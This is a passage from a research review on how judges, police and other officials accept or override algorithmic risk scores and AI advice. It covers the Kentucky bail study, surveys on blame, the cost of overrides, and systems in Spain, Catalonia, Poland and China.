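Psychologists have evidence that people can be either reluctant or inclined to rely on algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion" in 2015. Their participants became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes in its forecasts, even when it did better than a human. Logg and colleagues later described "algorithm appreciation", after finding that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from other people. Most participants in both sets of experiments were lay people making forecasts with no legal consequences.

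Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation conflict less than their names suggest, because aversion set in after people had seen the algorithm err. The overrides in Dane County don't fit this pattern, since most were more lenient than the tool's recommendations. Judges can see a tool err when it recommends release but not when it recommends cash bail (the selective labels problem), so one would expect them to lose faith in lenient advice first.

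Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, tested people closer to the courtroom. They surveyed 1,019 Americans with experience in policing or law, mostly lawyers, paralegals and police. Each respondent read short profiles of real defendants from Florida and estimated the chance that each would commit another felony within two years. The respondent then saw another estimate and could revise. The researchers varied at random whether they attributed this estimate to an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of people like the respondent, while keeping the number the same. They measured the result as follows:

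weight of advice = change in the respondent's estimate ÷ distance from the first estimate to the advice

Someone who starts at 40%, receives advice of 60% and settles on 45% has given the advice a weight of 0.25.

Respondents gave the algorithm's advice about 6% more weight than the judge's, and the judge's about 12% more than the survey's. Yet 79% gave the advice less than half weight, whatever its source, which is probably too little. Kennedy and colleagues note that in earlier work by Dressel and Farid, online participants with similar profiles predicted about as accurately as COMPAS. If these professionals predicted equally well, they should have moved their own forecasts roughly halfway towards one as accurate as COMPAS's.

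People's stated opinions of the algorithm poorly predicted how they used its advice. One respondent wrote that "Algorithms aren't super reliable for human behaviors" and then changed every estimate to match the algorithm's. Another called algorithms good but ignored the advice completely.

Kennedy and colleagues ran two further experiments with the same group. When deciding on warrants, respondents relied on a facial recognition match more than on an eyewitness or an anonymous informant. When choosing a sentence, they gave an algorithm's advice about as much weight as a judge's, but relied most on prosecutors and experienced probation officers. Professionals seem to favour whichever adviser they think knows most about the question, rather than algorithms as such.

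Only 2.8% of the respondents had been judges, too few for Kennedy and colleagues to analyse separately. The survey also described the algorithm as the work of computer scientists and criminal justice researchers who had analysed thousands of records, which may have made it seem more credible. But respondents committed to their own estimate before they saw any advice. A judge who sees the advice first has no estimate of their own to defend, so it could influence them more.

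Laboratory studies of risk scores mostly use lay participants. In one such study, mentioned earlier, advice changed only 7% of predictions (Grgić-Hlača et al., 2019). If participants could only answer yes or no, this figure understates how much the advice affected their beliefs, because someone who lowers their estimate of the chance of rearrest from 70% to 55% still answers yes.

In 2019, Green and Chen found that people who saw a risk score made better predictions than people who did not, but worse predictions than the score alone. Their response to the score also differed by the defendant's race, in a way that raised their risk estimates for black defendants. Participants in such studies have no more information about the defendant than the tool has, so most of their departures from its advice are likely to be mistakes. A judge who has heard the defence lawyer may have a good reason to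 depart from the advice. But extra information would not obviously prevent the uneven response by race, so that finding is harder to dismiss.

### What language models add

Unlike a risk score, a language model can produce arguments for its advice. A common worry is that its fluent, confident prose will make automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. The nearest evidence, again from medicine, is a randomised trial cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. Physicians in the trial showed automation bias when they made diagnoses with an advanced language model, even when the model was wrong.

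In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models argue. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours with cash prizes at stake. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems by about 13 to 14 points. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI.

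The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well for both humans and AI. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Confident language did not explain the gap, since the AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans.

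Under Bayes' rule, this is a bad way to be persuaded, because 37 claims from one source are not 37 independent pieces of evidence, and some of them may be false. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have left people less chance to think of counterarguments. If so, an adviser that answers every objection with another 300 words could weaken a judge's scrutiny while appearing to satisfy it.

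Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters less in court than in politics, because a judge often decides within hours or days of reading the advice, and the order stands even if the judge's opinion later reverts.

The participants were paid volunteers from online panels with nothing at stake in their answers. Judges must apply the law to a particular person, usually hear from an opposing side, and can check claims against a file. The AI also had instructions to persuade, which a court's system presumably would not. Experiments that give judges AI drafts are a closer test. Still, some of what Hackenburg and colleagues found probably applies to experts. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less, so knowledge made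 only a modest difference.

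## Does fear of blame push officials to follow the AI?

A judge who thinks an algorithm's advice is worthless may still follow it, for fear of being blamed if she ignores it and the case goes wrong. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Surden, 2019) considers a judge who releases a defendant despite a high automated risk score, after which the defendant commits a crime. Her critics can quote the precise-looking score she overrode, because it is in the court record. Had she followed the score, she could have cited it as her reason. Surden concludes that following the recommendation is safer for the judge.

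Surden thinks this is bad for courts as well as for defendants, because the score looks more exact than it is and responsibility shifts from the judge to the system. If a company owns the system, responsibility also leaves the public sector.

Fear of blame mostly pushes judges towards detention, because only a lenient decision can be seen to be a mistake (this is the selective labels problem again). McKay points out that loan officers are in the same position, since nobody learns whether an applicant they refused would have repaid.

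### How blame moves the threshold for release

Let p be the chance that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released. Let C be the cost to the judge of a mistake that everyone can see. Let D be the cost to her of detaining someone, which can include her own discomfort at jailing a person whom no court has convicted. Release costs her p × C on average and detention costs her D, so she releases the defendant when:

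p × C < D, which is the same as p < D ÷ C

Suppose C is 10 and D is 2. Only their ratio matters. She then releases anyone whose risk is below 20%. If a recommendation to release shields her from some of the blame, C might fall to 6. If going against a recommendation to detain makes a mistake look worse, C might rise to 14.

| Advice | Cost of a visible mistake (C) | Cost of detention (D) | She releases if the risk is below |
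|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Release | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| Detain | 14 | 2 | 14% |

The tool's recommendation can change the judge's decision without changing the judge's estimate of the risk. Without advice, the judge jails a defendant with a 25% risk and releases one with a 17% risk. But the judge will release the first defendant if the tool recommends release, and jail the second if it recommends detention.

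Advice changes p when it works as evidence, but fear of blame changes the threshold that p has to meet. These effects are hard to tell apart in court records because judges usually start receiving a new tool's predictions and recommendations on the same day. To separate them, a researcher needs a court where judges already had the predictions before the recommendations were added.

### What happened in Kentucky

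Kentucky's courts offer a test, because judges there already received defendants' risk levels when a June 2011 law began recommending no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright reasons that if recommendations matter only because they convey a prediction, this one should have changed nothing, since judges already knew the risk level. If recommendations reduce the consequences judges face for a visible mistake, lenient bail should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same for high-risk ones.

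She tested this on about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so she left those offences out.

In her first design, she compared how the rate of lenient bail, meaning no money bail, changed among low- and moderate-risk defendants, who got the recommendation, and among high-risk defendants, who never did. Before the law, 31% of the low- and moderate-risk group received lenient bail. That share rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about 50%.

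In her second design, she looked only at defendants near the cut-off. Someone with 13 points is hardly safer than someone with 14, but only the first got a recommendation of lenient bail. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often defendants just below each border received lenient bail than those just above it.

| Border | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
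| Moderate and high risk (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low and moderate risk (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

A gap already existed at the upper border before the law. Judges were told that people with 14 points were "high" rather than "moderate" risk, and those people were also more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences remained after the law, so Albright attributes the extra 6.2 percentage points to the recommendation. Only 16% of defendants with 14 points received lenient bail, so 6.2 percentage points is an increase of roughly 40%.

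The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so part of the change may have come from judges hearing the risk level for the first time rather than from the recommendation. People on both sides of the lower border got the same recommendation but different labels, so comparing them shows the effect of the label. It made a difference of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points once every judge had to hear it. Dividing 7.9 by 9.9 suggests that judges had used the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright puts the effect of the recommendation between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase in lenient bail of 30–40% for these marginal cases. An earlier version of the paper, from March 2024, gave 50%, and other writers still quote that figure.

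The possible size of the effect depends heavily on the 80% estimate, which comes from less than three months of data from before the law. If judges had used the levels in only half of cases, the effect could be anywhere from zero to 6.2 points by the same calculation.

Another of Albright's checks does not depend on that estimate. She looked at people arrested for a misdemeanor who had no risk factors, meaning no missed court dates, pending cases, or convictions. This group made up 7% of cases. Judges could see without the tool that these people were low risk, so the label could hardly have changed their assessment. Lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group, from 66%. This is the best evidence in the study that a recommendation can change decisions without supplying any information about the defendant.

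### Was it really blame?

The Kentucky results fit blame shifting well. The recommendation gave judges someone else to blame, and they became more lenient in exactly the cases where it applied. McKay quotes Albright as saying that some of the blame for a lenient choice may now go to the legislature.

Officials elsewhere have said similar things. Albright cites a report that judges in New York City, after attempts at bail reform, routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. She also describes a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. A school therapist who used software to flag students at risk of harming themselves was reluctant to let a student go once the software had rated that student high risk.

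However, Albright did not measure blame or ask any judge about it, and her results have other possible explanations. A state legislature, unlike a software company, has authority over judges, and some Kentucky judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought it was their job to respect the legislature's wishes. Others may have come to agree that the state was jailing too many people. In the model, that change of view would raise D, the cost of detention, and have much the same effect as lowering C. Albright is more cautious about the mechanism in an undated abstract of the study, where she writes of changes in the cost of certain decisions and in preferences but does not mention liability.

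The recommendation may also have given judges some information about risk. A judge can't tell from the label "moderate risk" whether the chance of trouble is 10% or 40%. A judge who learned that the state wanted moderate-risk defendants released without money bail could reasonably infer that most of them were fairly safe. This would explain some of the change near the cut-off, though not much of it among people with clean records.

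Those people are a slight puzzle for the blame theory too. Suppose a judge believes that a first-time arrestee has a 5% risk and still demands money. With D at 2, her C must be above 40, far higher than in the example above. Some judges may be that frightened of a scandal. Others may have demanded money out of habit and stopped when someone suggested an alternative. Judges also had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, and even that small chore may have discouraged some of them.

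Related research leaves the same ambiguity. Bushway, Owens and Piehl, whom Albright cites, studied cases in which officials had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Recommendations that were mistakenly high or low still affected the sentences judges gave. Judges may have felt safer near the official number, but anchoring would produce the same result. Hausman, whom she also cites, found that the American immigration authorities released half as many people after their software stopped recommending release, but the software's predictions changed at the same time.

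The effect on who went to jail in Kentucky was much smaller than the effect on money bail. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by only 4 points, when full compliance would have raised it by 37. Presumably many of the people whom judges excused from paying would have found the money anyway. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without having to post bail rose by 13 points in the months after the mandate, which is close to Albright's figure, but says that judges who appear to ignore recommendations have undercut the success of risk assessments.

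The change may not have lasted either. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) cites an evaluation by Megan Stevenson, which found that Kentucky judges' use of the scores rose sharply and then fell just as sharply as early support from officials waned. The fall is hard to explain if judges only wanted legal cover, because a recommendation in a statute still provides cover after people stop promoting it. Perhaps judges felt protected only while senior officials visibly supported the policy.

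### Does the public blame judges less for following an algorithm?

Part of Surden's argument is that people will go easier on a judge who followed the score than on one who defied it. Researchers tested this prediction in surveys of American adults, beginning in June 2021, with a scenario much like his.

In the scenario, a judge must sentence a repeat drunk driver to prison or probation. In every version she grants probation, and the man drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. Some respondents read that the judge had decided alone. Others read that she had advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and had either followed advice to grant probation or rejected advice to imprison him. Respondents then rated how much they blamed her, from 1 to 10.

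The first study combined two samples, of 923 and 1,842 people. The researchers had predicted, as Surden would, that following the algorithm would reduce blame and defying it would increase blame. Instead, blame was higher in both cases than when the judge decided alone, by about 9% of the scale when she followed the algorithm and about 6% when she defied it. Even the larger increase is less than one point out of ten. Respondents blamed the algorithm when it gave bad advice, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. Whether the advice came from the algorithm, the probation officer or both made no significant difference.

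The second study, in March 2022, used 1,423 new respondents and only three versions, in which the judge decided alone, followed the algorithm or defied it. Blame again went up slightly in both algorithm versions, but neither increase was statistically significant. Following an algorithm therefore probably makes little or no difference to how much the public blames a judge. The 9% is too small and unreliable to show that following the algorithm gets judges into trouble. In the first study, respondents' willingness to vote for the judge did not change either.

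Blame varied with how much respondents trusted experts, which the average doesn't show. When the judge defied the algorithm, the respondents with the most trust in experts blamed her about 33% more than those with the least. When she followed it, they blamed her about 17% less, although this pattern was weak. Most respondents did not trust experts enough to blame her more for defying the algorithm. Many seem to have thought it reasonable for a judge to ignore an algorithm, even when a death followed.

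The researchers also asked whose judgement should have carried the most weight. Respondents who read that the judge had followed the algorithm were more likely to say that she should have relied more on herself, and people who said this blamed her more. Some added comments such as "they hold the office". The researchers estimate that this belief accounts for about 66% of the extra blame for following the algorithm. But the extra blame in the second study was small enough to be due to chance, so there may be no effect to explain, and the researchers advise caution about the estimate. The answers do suggest why blame is hard to pass on, since people who think judging is the judge's own job are likely to see following the algorithm as a failure to do it.

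Reading a one-paragraph, neutral account in a survey is very different from following a real scandal, in which a grieving family may appear on television and a rival candidate may read the risk score aloud. The versions with advice were also worded a little differently from the version without it, which could have affected the answers. And the algorithm in the scenario was only an adviser, whereas a statute backed Kentucky's recommendation. A judge who says "the legislature recommended this" may get more sympathy than one who says "the software recommended this", but the surveys did not test that.

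### Blame that officials expect

The surveys and the Kentucky study can both be right. C in the model is the penalty the judge expects when she makes the decision, so the public's actual reaction affects her decision only if she predicts it correctly. A judge who wrongly believes that a recommendation will protect her still has a higher threshold for release.

Judges have little chance to correct such a belief, because few ever release someone who goes on to kill, and those who do can't find out how the public would have reacted if the score had been different. They learn mostly from the worst stories about their colleagues. One judge told Esthappan that such coverage reminds her the same thing could have happened to her or any of her colleagues. In one county, judges had a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making a decision today that would put them in the paper tomorrow.

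Officials' fear of blame may also be more accurate than the surveys make it look. The surveys measure average opinion, but a judge worries about the people who can damage her career, such as a reporter, a prosecutor, an election opponent, or perhaps a few thousand angry voters. If these people trust experts more than the public does, defying the algorithm could be risky for her even though most voters wouldn't care.

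Elections offer a test because a visible mistake can hurt an official more when a vote is near, while the tool stays the same. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behaviour shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so following the tool more often did not obviously make anyone safer.

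This is close to what Surden's argument predicts, and the return to normal makes it unlikely that the judges had come to value the tool more. But elections may just make judges tougher on defendants who look dangerous, who are largely the people the tool recommends detaining. The same pattern could then appear even if no judge considered the recommendation.

The figures for the whole period also suggest that fear of blame had limits. The data cover 38,953 bail hearings before 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for re-election in 2017. The tool recommended detention in a fifth of cases, but Angelova and colleagues report that 67% of those defendants were released before their cases ended. Judges would be unlikely to override the tool so often if they believed that doing so could end their careers.

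Fear of blame can also push judges away from the advice. Esthappan describes earlier work by the same team, which studied judges after police arrested a released defendant from the area for a violent crime. Judges uninvolved in that case became more likely to depart from the risk scores in order to be harsher. The scores had not changed, but leniency now felt more dangerous. Tennis umpires face a similar pressure when a machine can publicly overrule their calls, because it makes some mistakes more embarrassing than others.

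The effect of blame depends on what the AI recommends. Fear of a scandal pushes a judge toward detention, as does a recommendation to detain. A recommendation to release has to overcome that fear, which it can do only if the judge believes someone else will share the blame. Kentucky's legislature may have led some judges to believe this, and low risk scores may have done the same for judges sentencing sex offenders in Virginia.

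### Citing the score when it helps

Judges can also use a score to defend a decision they would have made anyway. Esthappan, a sociologist at Northwestern University, interviewed 27 judges from four large American courts that use risk scores in pretrial hearings. The interviews took place between July 2022 and July 2023 and covered 44% of the judges who handled such hearings there, a good proportion for a group that rarely takes part in research. He also spent 50 hours observing one of the courts.

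Most of the hearings he observed opened with a ritual mention of the tool. Judges announced that "the decisions I make today are guided by a statistically validated risk assessment". They then cited the score as a reason if it suited them, and otherwise said they were ruling "despite" the score and gave a brief moral assessment of the case.

In one hearing, a public defender argued for the release of a man with a low score who faced felony battery charges involving a gun with an extended magazine. The judge, whom Esthappan calls Garcia, interrupted to order detention and said that the nature of the charge outweighed the score. Months earlier, she had told Esthappan that the tool ignored such weapons, which she called "straight up killing machines". Her decision may well have been sound, since the score left out something important, but it also shows that a low score can have little effect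 on a judge who has made up her mind.

Esthappan concludes that judges invoke the scores selectively to legitimise punitive decisions. Judges have to justify harshness in law as well as in public, so a score can be useful to them even though, in the threshold model, a harsh decision needs no cover because nobody can prove it wrong. They must impose the least restrictive conditions that will get the defendant back to court and protect the community. A high score helps a judge explain why cash bail or electronic monitoring meets that test, and sounds more convincing than a hunch.

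Esthappan's interviews are more mixed than his conclusion suggests. A judge he calls Hall admitted to citing the score when a victim wanted someone locked up and Hall did not. Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack, because the number reflected an old criminal record. Both judges were being lenient, though Hall cited the score and Garcia rejected it. The interviews show most clearly that judges treat the scores as optional support for whatever they think is right. It is plausible that this makes them harsher overall, since harshness does not hurt them politically, but Esthappan acknowledges that he did not systematically measure the effect on release decisions.

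Because of this habit, court records don't reliably show whether a score influenced a decision. A judge who had already settled on cash bail may cite a high score that changed nothing. Hall may have released some people only because the score gave him something to tell the victim, so in those cases it did change the outcome. The transcripts would look alike in both situations. A judge who detains someone for fear of defying a high score may never mention the score.

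## How do procedures turn advice into the default decision?

The judges whom Esthappan observed could set a risk score aside by saying that they were ruling "despite" it. Other officials have to do much more to reject advice. They may need to change an entry on a screen, write a justification and get a superior's approval, and still finish the day's other cases on time. Accepting the advice may take one click, so procedure makes it far easier than rejecting it, even though the law allows both.

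### What makes an override expensive

A default is the outcome that follows if the official does nothing. An official given a blank form has to form a view of the case to reach a decision. If the software has already filled in "medium risk", that becomes the decision unless she changes it. An official who is tired, unsure or indifferent then ends up with the tool's answer even if it never persuaded her. Anchoring, by contrast, affects people who do make their own judgement.

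Some systems also require officials to give written reasons only when they override the advice. This discourages careless or prejudiced departures from the advice, but an official who accepts bad advice has no such prompt to think again. An official who overrides the advice also leaves signed proof that she saw it and rejected it, which she may regret if the case goes badly.

When an official needs a supervisor's approval to override the advice, the supervisor can block overrides but never reviews acceptances. Suppose the official wants to override the advice in ten cases and her supervisor would approve seven. The requirement directly prevents three overrides, and it will probably prevent more over time because she will stop submitting the kinds of cases her supervisor rejects.

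Managers can also count how often each official overrides the tool. Someone who overrides 15% of recommendations in an office that averages 4% looks like a problem, even though the count does not show who was right. The COMPAS guide tells agencies to expect disagreement in about 10% of cases, and a nervous manager could easily read that as a limit. Monitoring could instead encourage officials to disagree if managers saw constant agreement as a warning sign and questioned those who never override the tool.

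Lack of time makes all of this worse. The number of overrides an official can afford in a day is:

affordable overrides = (working time − number of cases × time per accepted case) ÷ extra time per override

Suppose she works 450 minutes a day, needs 13 minutes for a case if she accepts the advice, and needs 15 minutes more if she overrides it.

| Cases per day | Minutes for the basic work | Minutes left | Overrides she can afford | Highest possible override rate |
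|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 390 | 60 | 4 | 13% |
| 32 | 416 | 34 | 2 | 6% |
| 34 | 442 | 8 | 0 | 0% |

If she thinks the tool is wrong in a fifth of cases, she would like to override it in six of the day's 30 cases, but she has time to override only four. With 34 cases, she has time to override none, although her opinion of the tool is the same.

Real officials can get around this by staying late, letting a backlog build up or spending less time on each case. But an official who reads less of the file is less likely to notice when the advice is wrong.

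### When the default changed in American immigration detention

A good test of a default's effect would change only the default. The closest example is Hausman's study of American immigration detention, which Albright cites. Immigration officers decide whether to hold people during their deportation cases, and software advised them. After the software stopped recommending release, releases fell by about half.

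Officers could still release someone, but they no longer had a recommendation to support that decision. This fits well with the idea of a default, but also with blame shifting.

The software's predictions changed at the same time, so some of the fall in releases may have come from officers who saw higher risk ratings and believed them. An agency that removes a recommendation to release people presumably also wants fewer releases, and may have told its officers so in other ways. Comparing people whose predicted risk stayed the same would address the first problem but not the second. The study is therefore good evidence that releases fell sharply when the whole package changed, but weaker evidence about the effect of removing the recommendation alone.

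### Three European systems with few overrides

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to protect victims of domestic violence. An officer enters the woman's answers to a series of questions, and the software produces a score from no risk to extreme risk. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, each level comes with a package of protection measures. At the lowest levels, officers occasionally check on the woman discreetly. At the highest, they may give her an alarm button, track the aggressor or guard her house. The officer also sends the form and the score to the prosecutors and judges handling her case, so a default score that the officer accepts can later reach a judge who is considering a restraining order.

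The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation, reports that the police train officers to overrule VioGén's risk score when the evidence calls for it. Officials said that officers accept the score about 95% of the time. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same figure. Eticas, a foundation that audits algorithms, says it had to study VioGén from the outside because its offer of a free internal audit did not lead to one (Eticas, 2024). Its figure therefore probably comes from official statements too, and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

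Accepting a low score can be a terrible mistake. About 8% of women with a negligible score and 14% with a low one reported being harmed again. A judicial review of 98 killings found that 55 involved women with one of those two scores. These figures do not show that officers would have judged better on their own, because we don't know how they would have rated the same women. After questions about the system's effectiveness, the Spanish government announced a major overhaul, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

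RisCanvi, a tool used in Catalan prisons, estimates the risk that an inmate will reoffend, harm himself, be violent in prison or fail to return from leave. Staff assess inmates about every six months, and the results inform decisions on leave, transfers and parole. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that about 750 people used it daily. About a hundred of them were "validators", who decided whether the computed risk level fitted the information their colleagues had entered. Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, said the validators' risk level matched the algorithm's in 95% of cases, "if not more".

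His estimate implies an override rate of 5% or less. A figure of 3% also circulates, which would be compatible with his estimate, but no official data seem to confirm it. For its audit, *Informe Tiresias* (2024), Dribia Data Research had access to 220,672 assessments. The audit's table of "discrepancies" counts how often the auditors' reconstruction of the formula disagreed with the recorded output, so it does not measure overrides.

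In 2023, Catalan prison boards made 45,387 decisions on inmates' classification and leave, or about 870 a week, on top of their decisions about treatment and transfers.

From 2014 to 2019, Poland used software to profile unemployed people. The software combined 24 pieces of information about a person, 16 of which a clerk entered during an interview, and proposed one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could apply for. People with the second profile had the widest choice, while those with the third could in practice get very little. The clerk had the final say but had to justify the decision only if it differed from the software's proposal.

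According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics suggested that clerks overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) later put the figure at below 4%, so the often-quoted "under 1%" is best treated as an early figure.

| System | What the official can change | Reported override rate | Basis for the figure |
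|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén, Spain | A victim's risk level | About 5% | Officials' statements to the press |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia | An inmate's risk level | 5% or less | One official's estimate in an interview |
| Profiling, Poland | An unemployed person's profile | Just under 1%, later under 4% | Early statistics and an academic study |

The rates in the table concern the risk level or profile. Officials make further decisions after that, so a Catalan validator who accepts a "low" rating does not release anyone by doing so.

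### How much of this agreement is influence?

A low override rate does not prove that the advice changed anything. Most RisCanvi ratings are low, and when one answer is so common, people and software will often agree even if the software has no influence. Suppose a tool rates 90% of inmates as low risk, and officials who never see its output also rate 90% as low risk, choosing them at random. They will agree on "low" in 81% of cases (0.9 × 0.9) and on "not low" in another 1% (0.1 × 0.1), for a total of 82%. Officials who know something about the inmates would agree with the tool more often.

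The agreement rate can also hide disagreement, because an official may change the information she enters instead of the result. The Dribia audit works through RisCanvi's short formula for violence inside prison, which starts from zero and uses these points:

| Fact about the inmate | Points |
|---|---|
| Convicted, not awaiting trial | −3 |
| History of violence | +3 |
| Bad conduct in prison | +3 |
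| Problems with drugs or alcohol | +3 |
| Lack of money | +2 |

The cut-off for high risk is 5. Suppose a convicted man has a violent history and no money. He scores 2, which is low. A psychologist who thinks he is dangerous could override the rating and explain why. She could also decide that his drinking counts as a problem, which would add 3 points and bring him up to the cut-off. The file would then show her agreeing with the algorithm. In practice, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that Polish clerks sometimes adjusted the data to get a different profile.

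None of the three reported figures comes with an agreement rate for officials who couldn't see the advice, but there are some signs that the advice had an effect. The Polish evidence is the most persuasive, because trust in the tool cannot easily explain why overrides were so rare. AlgorithmWatch describes an official evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. Both pressures would be expected to discourage overrides, though a clerk who found profiling pointless may also not have cared which profile the tool assigned.

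The ministry had tuned its formula, without disclosing this, so that about 60% of people would land in the second profile and 20% in each of the others. The law referred to matching help to a person's needs, but a clerk who accepted the default was also accepting a decision about how to ration money, which makes the clerks' acquiescence more troubling.

Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied Catalonia's RisCanvi tool, writes that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If staff would be harsher on their own but match the tool in 95% of cases, it may well be moving some of them towards leniency. This evidence is only suggestive, because his comparison and Camps's estimate may not cover the same decisions.

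Martínez Cristóbal goes much further, arguing that in both Spanish systems, automation bias and a culture of institutional caution have led professionals to put their own judgement aside, so that human oversight does not work in practice. He may be right, but his evidence consists of legislation, technical evaluations and institutional documents, which can't show what an officer would have decided without a score. Experiments can come closer to showing this. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict, with help from a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, whether released prisoners would commit new crimes. Such studies can show how a score affects a prediction, but participants don't work under a backlog or answer to a supervisor, as an officer might.

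### Chinese courts

China's courts combine most of these procedures and apply them to judges. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), which compares AI in the courts of Brazil, China and the United States, describes how the Chinese systems developed. One reason for them is that since 1978 the number of cases has grown about 30-fold while the number of judges has only tripled, so the average judge now has roughly ten times as many cases. The government also wants to lead the world in AI and to monitor its judges more closely.

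The Same Type Case Reference system, which dates from 2015, is a family of programs that find similar past cases. A judge uploads a complaint or a hearing record and receives comparable judgments. The software can also suggest an outcome, calculate the expected sentence and summarise the usual remedies, and some versions draft the judgment. Accountability rules require judges to decide consistently with earlier cases. Ferrari and colleagues write that part of the purpose is to strengthen supervision of ordinary judges and restrict their discretion.

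Consistency benefits defendants, who should not get very different sentences for the same crime. But the "usual" sentence is only usual among the cases in the database. China's public collection of judgments holds about 160 million documents, but courts have not published everything, and nobody has fully accounted for what is missing.

In 2024 the Supreme People's Court introduced FaXin, a large AI model for legal work. According to Ferrari and colleagues, the system sends an alert for supervisory review whenever a judge's decision differs from its recommendation. It also time-stamps every action, and the record feeds into the judge's performance review. FaXin draws heavily on past judgments, so an alert would often mean that the judge has departed from them. A judge who cares about promotion then has a reason to follow the model's recommendation even when she thinks it is wrong.

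This would be the strongest procedural pressure of any system described here, but Ferrari and colleagues take their account of the alerts and performance reviews from an unpublished manuscript by Ernest Lim and Ilya Akdemir. The incentive is easy to understand, but its size is unknown because the account does not show how often alerts go out, how often supervisors act on them or whether any judge has suffered for ignoring one.

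AI-drafted judgments create another kind of default, because the judge starts with a finished text. In Hangzhou, a system called Xiao Zhi ("Little Wisdom") has been in use since 2019. It began with simple financial cases and now analyses filings, summarises disputes, evaluates evidence and drafts documents. One widely publicised case in which a court used it took under 30 minutes from start to finish. In some settings, judges have to explain in writing why they disagree with the AI but not why they agree, as Polish clerks did.

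Formally, all of this is only assistance. Under the Supreme People's Court's December 2022 opinion on AI in the courts, AI may not decide cases in place of judges, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges bear the final responsibility, and users may decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time. AI output may serve only as a reference, but the opinion allows this both in deciding cases and in supervising and managing trials. The second use leaves room for the kind of monitoring that can make the advice hard to refuse. Ferrari and colleagues also repeat a claim that a "robojudge" can itself decide some online shopping, product liability and copyright disputes, which is hard to reconcile with the opinion unless a human judge formally approves each result.

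Much less is known about the everyday use of these systems than about what they can do. Ferrari and colleagues say it is unclear how many decisions involve AI, or whether the parties to a case can object to its use. Parties see the final judgment but not the data or algorithms that shaped it.

The best-documented example is Shanghai's System 206, in development since 2017, which helps with fact-finding and checking evidence in criminal cases. The studies that Ferrari and colleagues cite, one of them from 2025, suggest that it has not fully delivered the promised benefits, which are uneven, and that its use is concentrated in simple, high-volume cases. These findings are a reason for caution about publicity on Chinese robot judges. But simple cases are very numerous, and they are where a hurried judge is most likely to accept a draft unchanged.

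The software's influence could also grow without anyone intending it. If judges accept a recommended sentence of 24 months because it is the usual one, their judgments enter the database and make 24 months look even more usual. A later judge who thinks 18 months would be fair then faces more cases with 24-month sentences, some of which were decided that way only because earlier judges followed the software.

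### Where an override costs nothing

American judges who receive risk scores have mostly worked under much lighter procedures. In Dane County, the judge could simply issue a different order from the one advised, and did so in about a quarter of cases with advice, roughly five times the rate reported for Spanish police. Pennsylvania's judges could ignore their tool, and most of those Pruss interviewed did.

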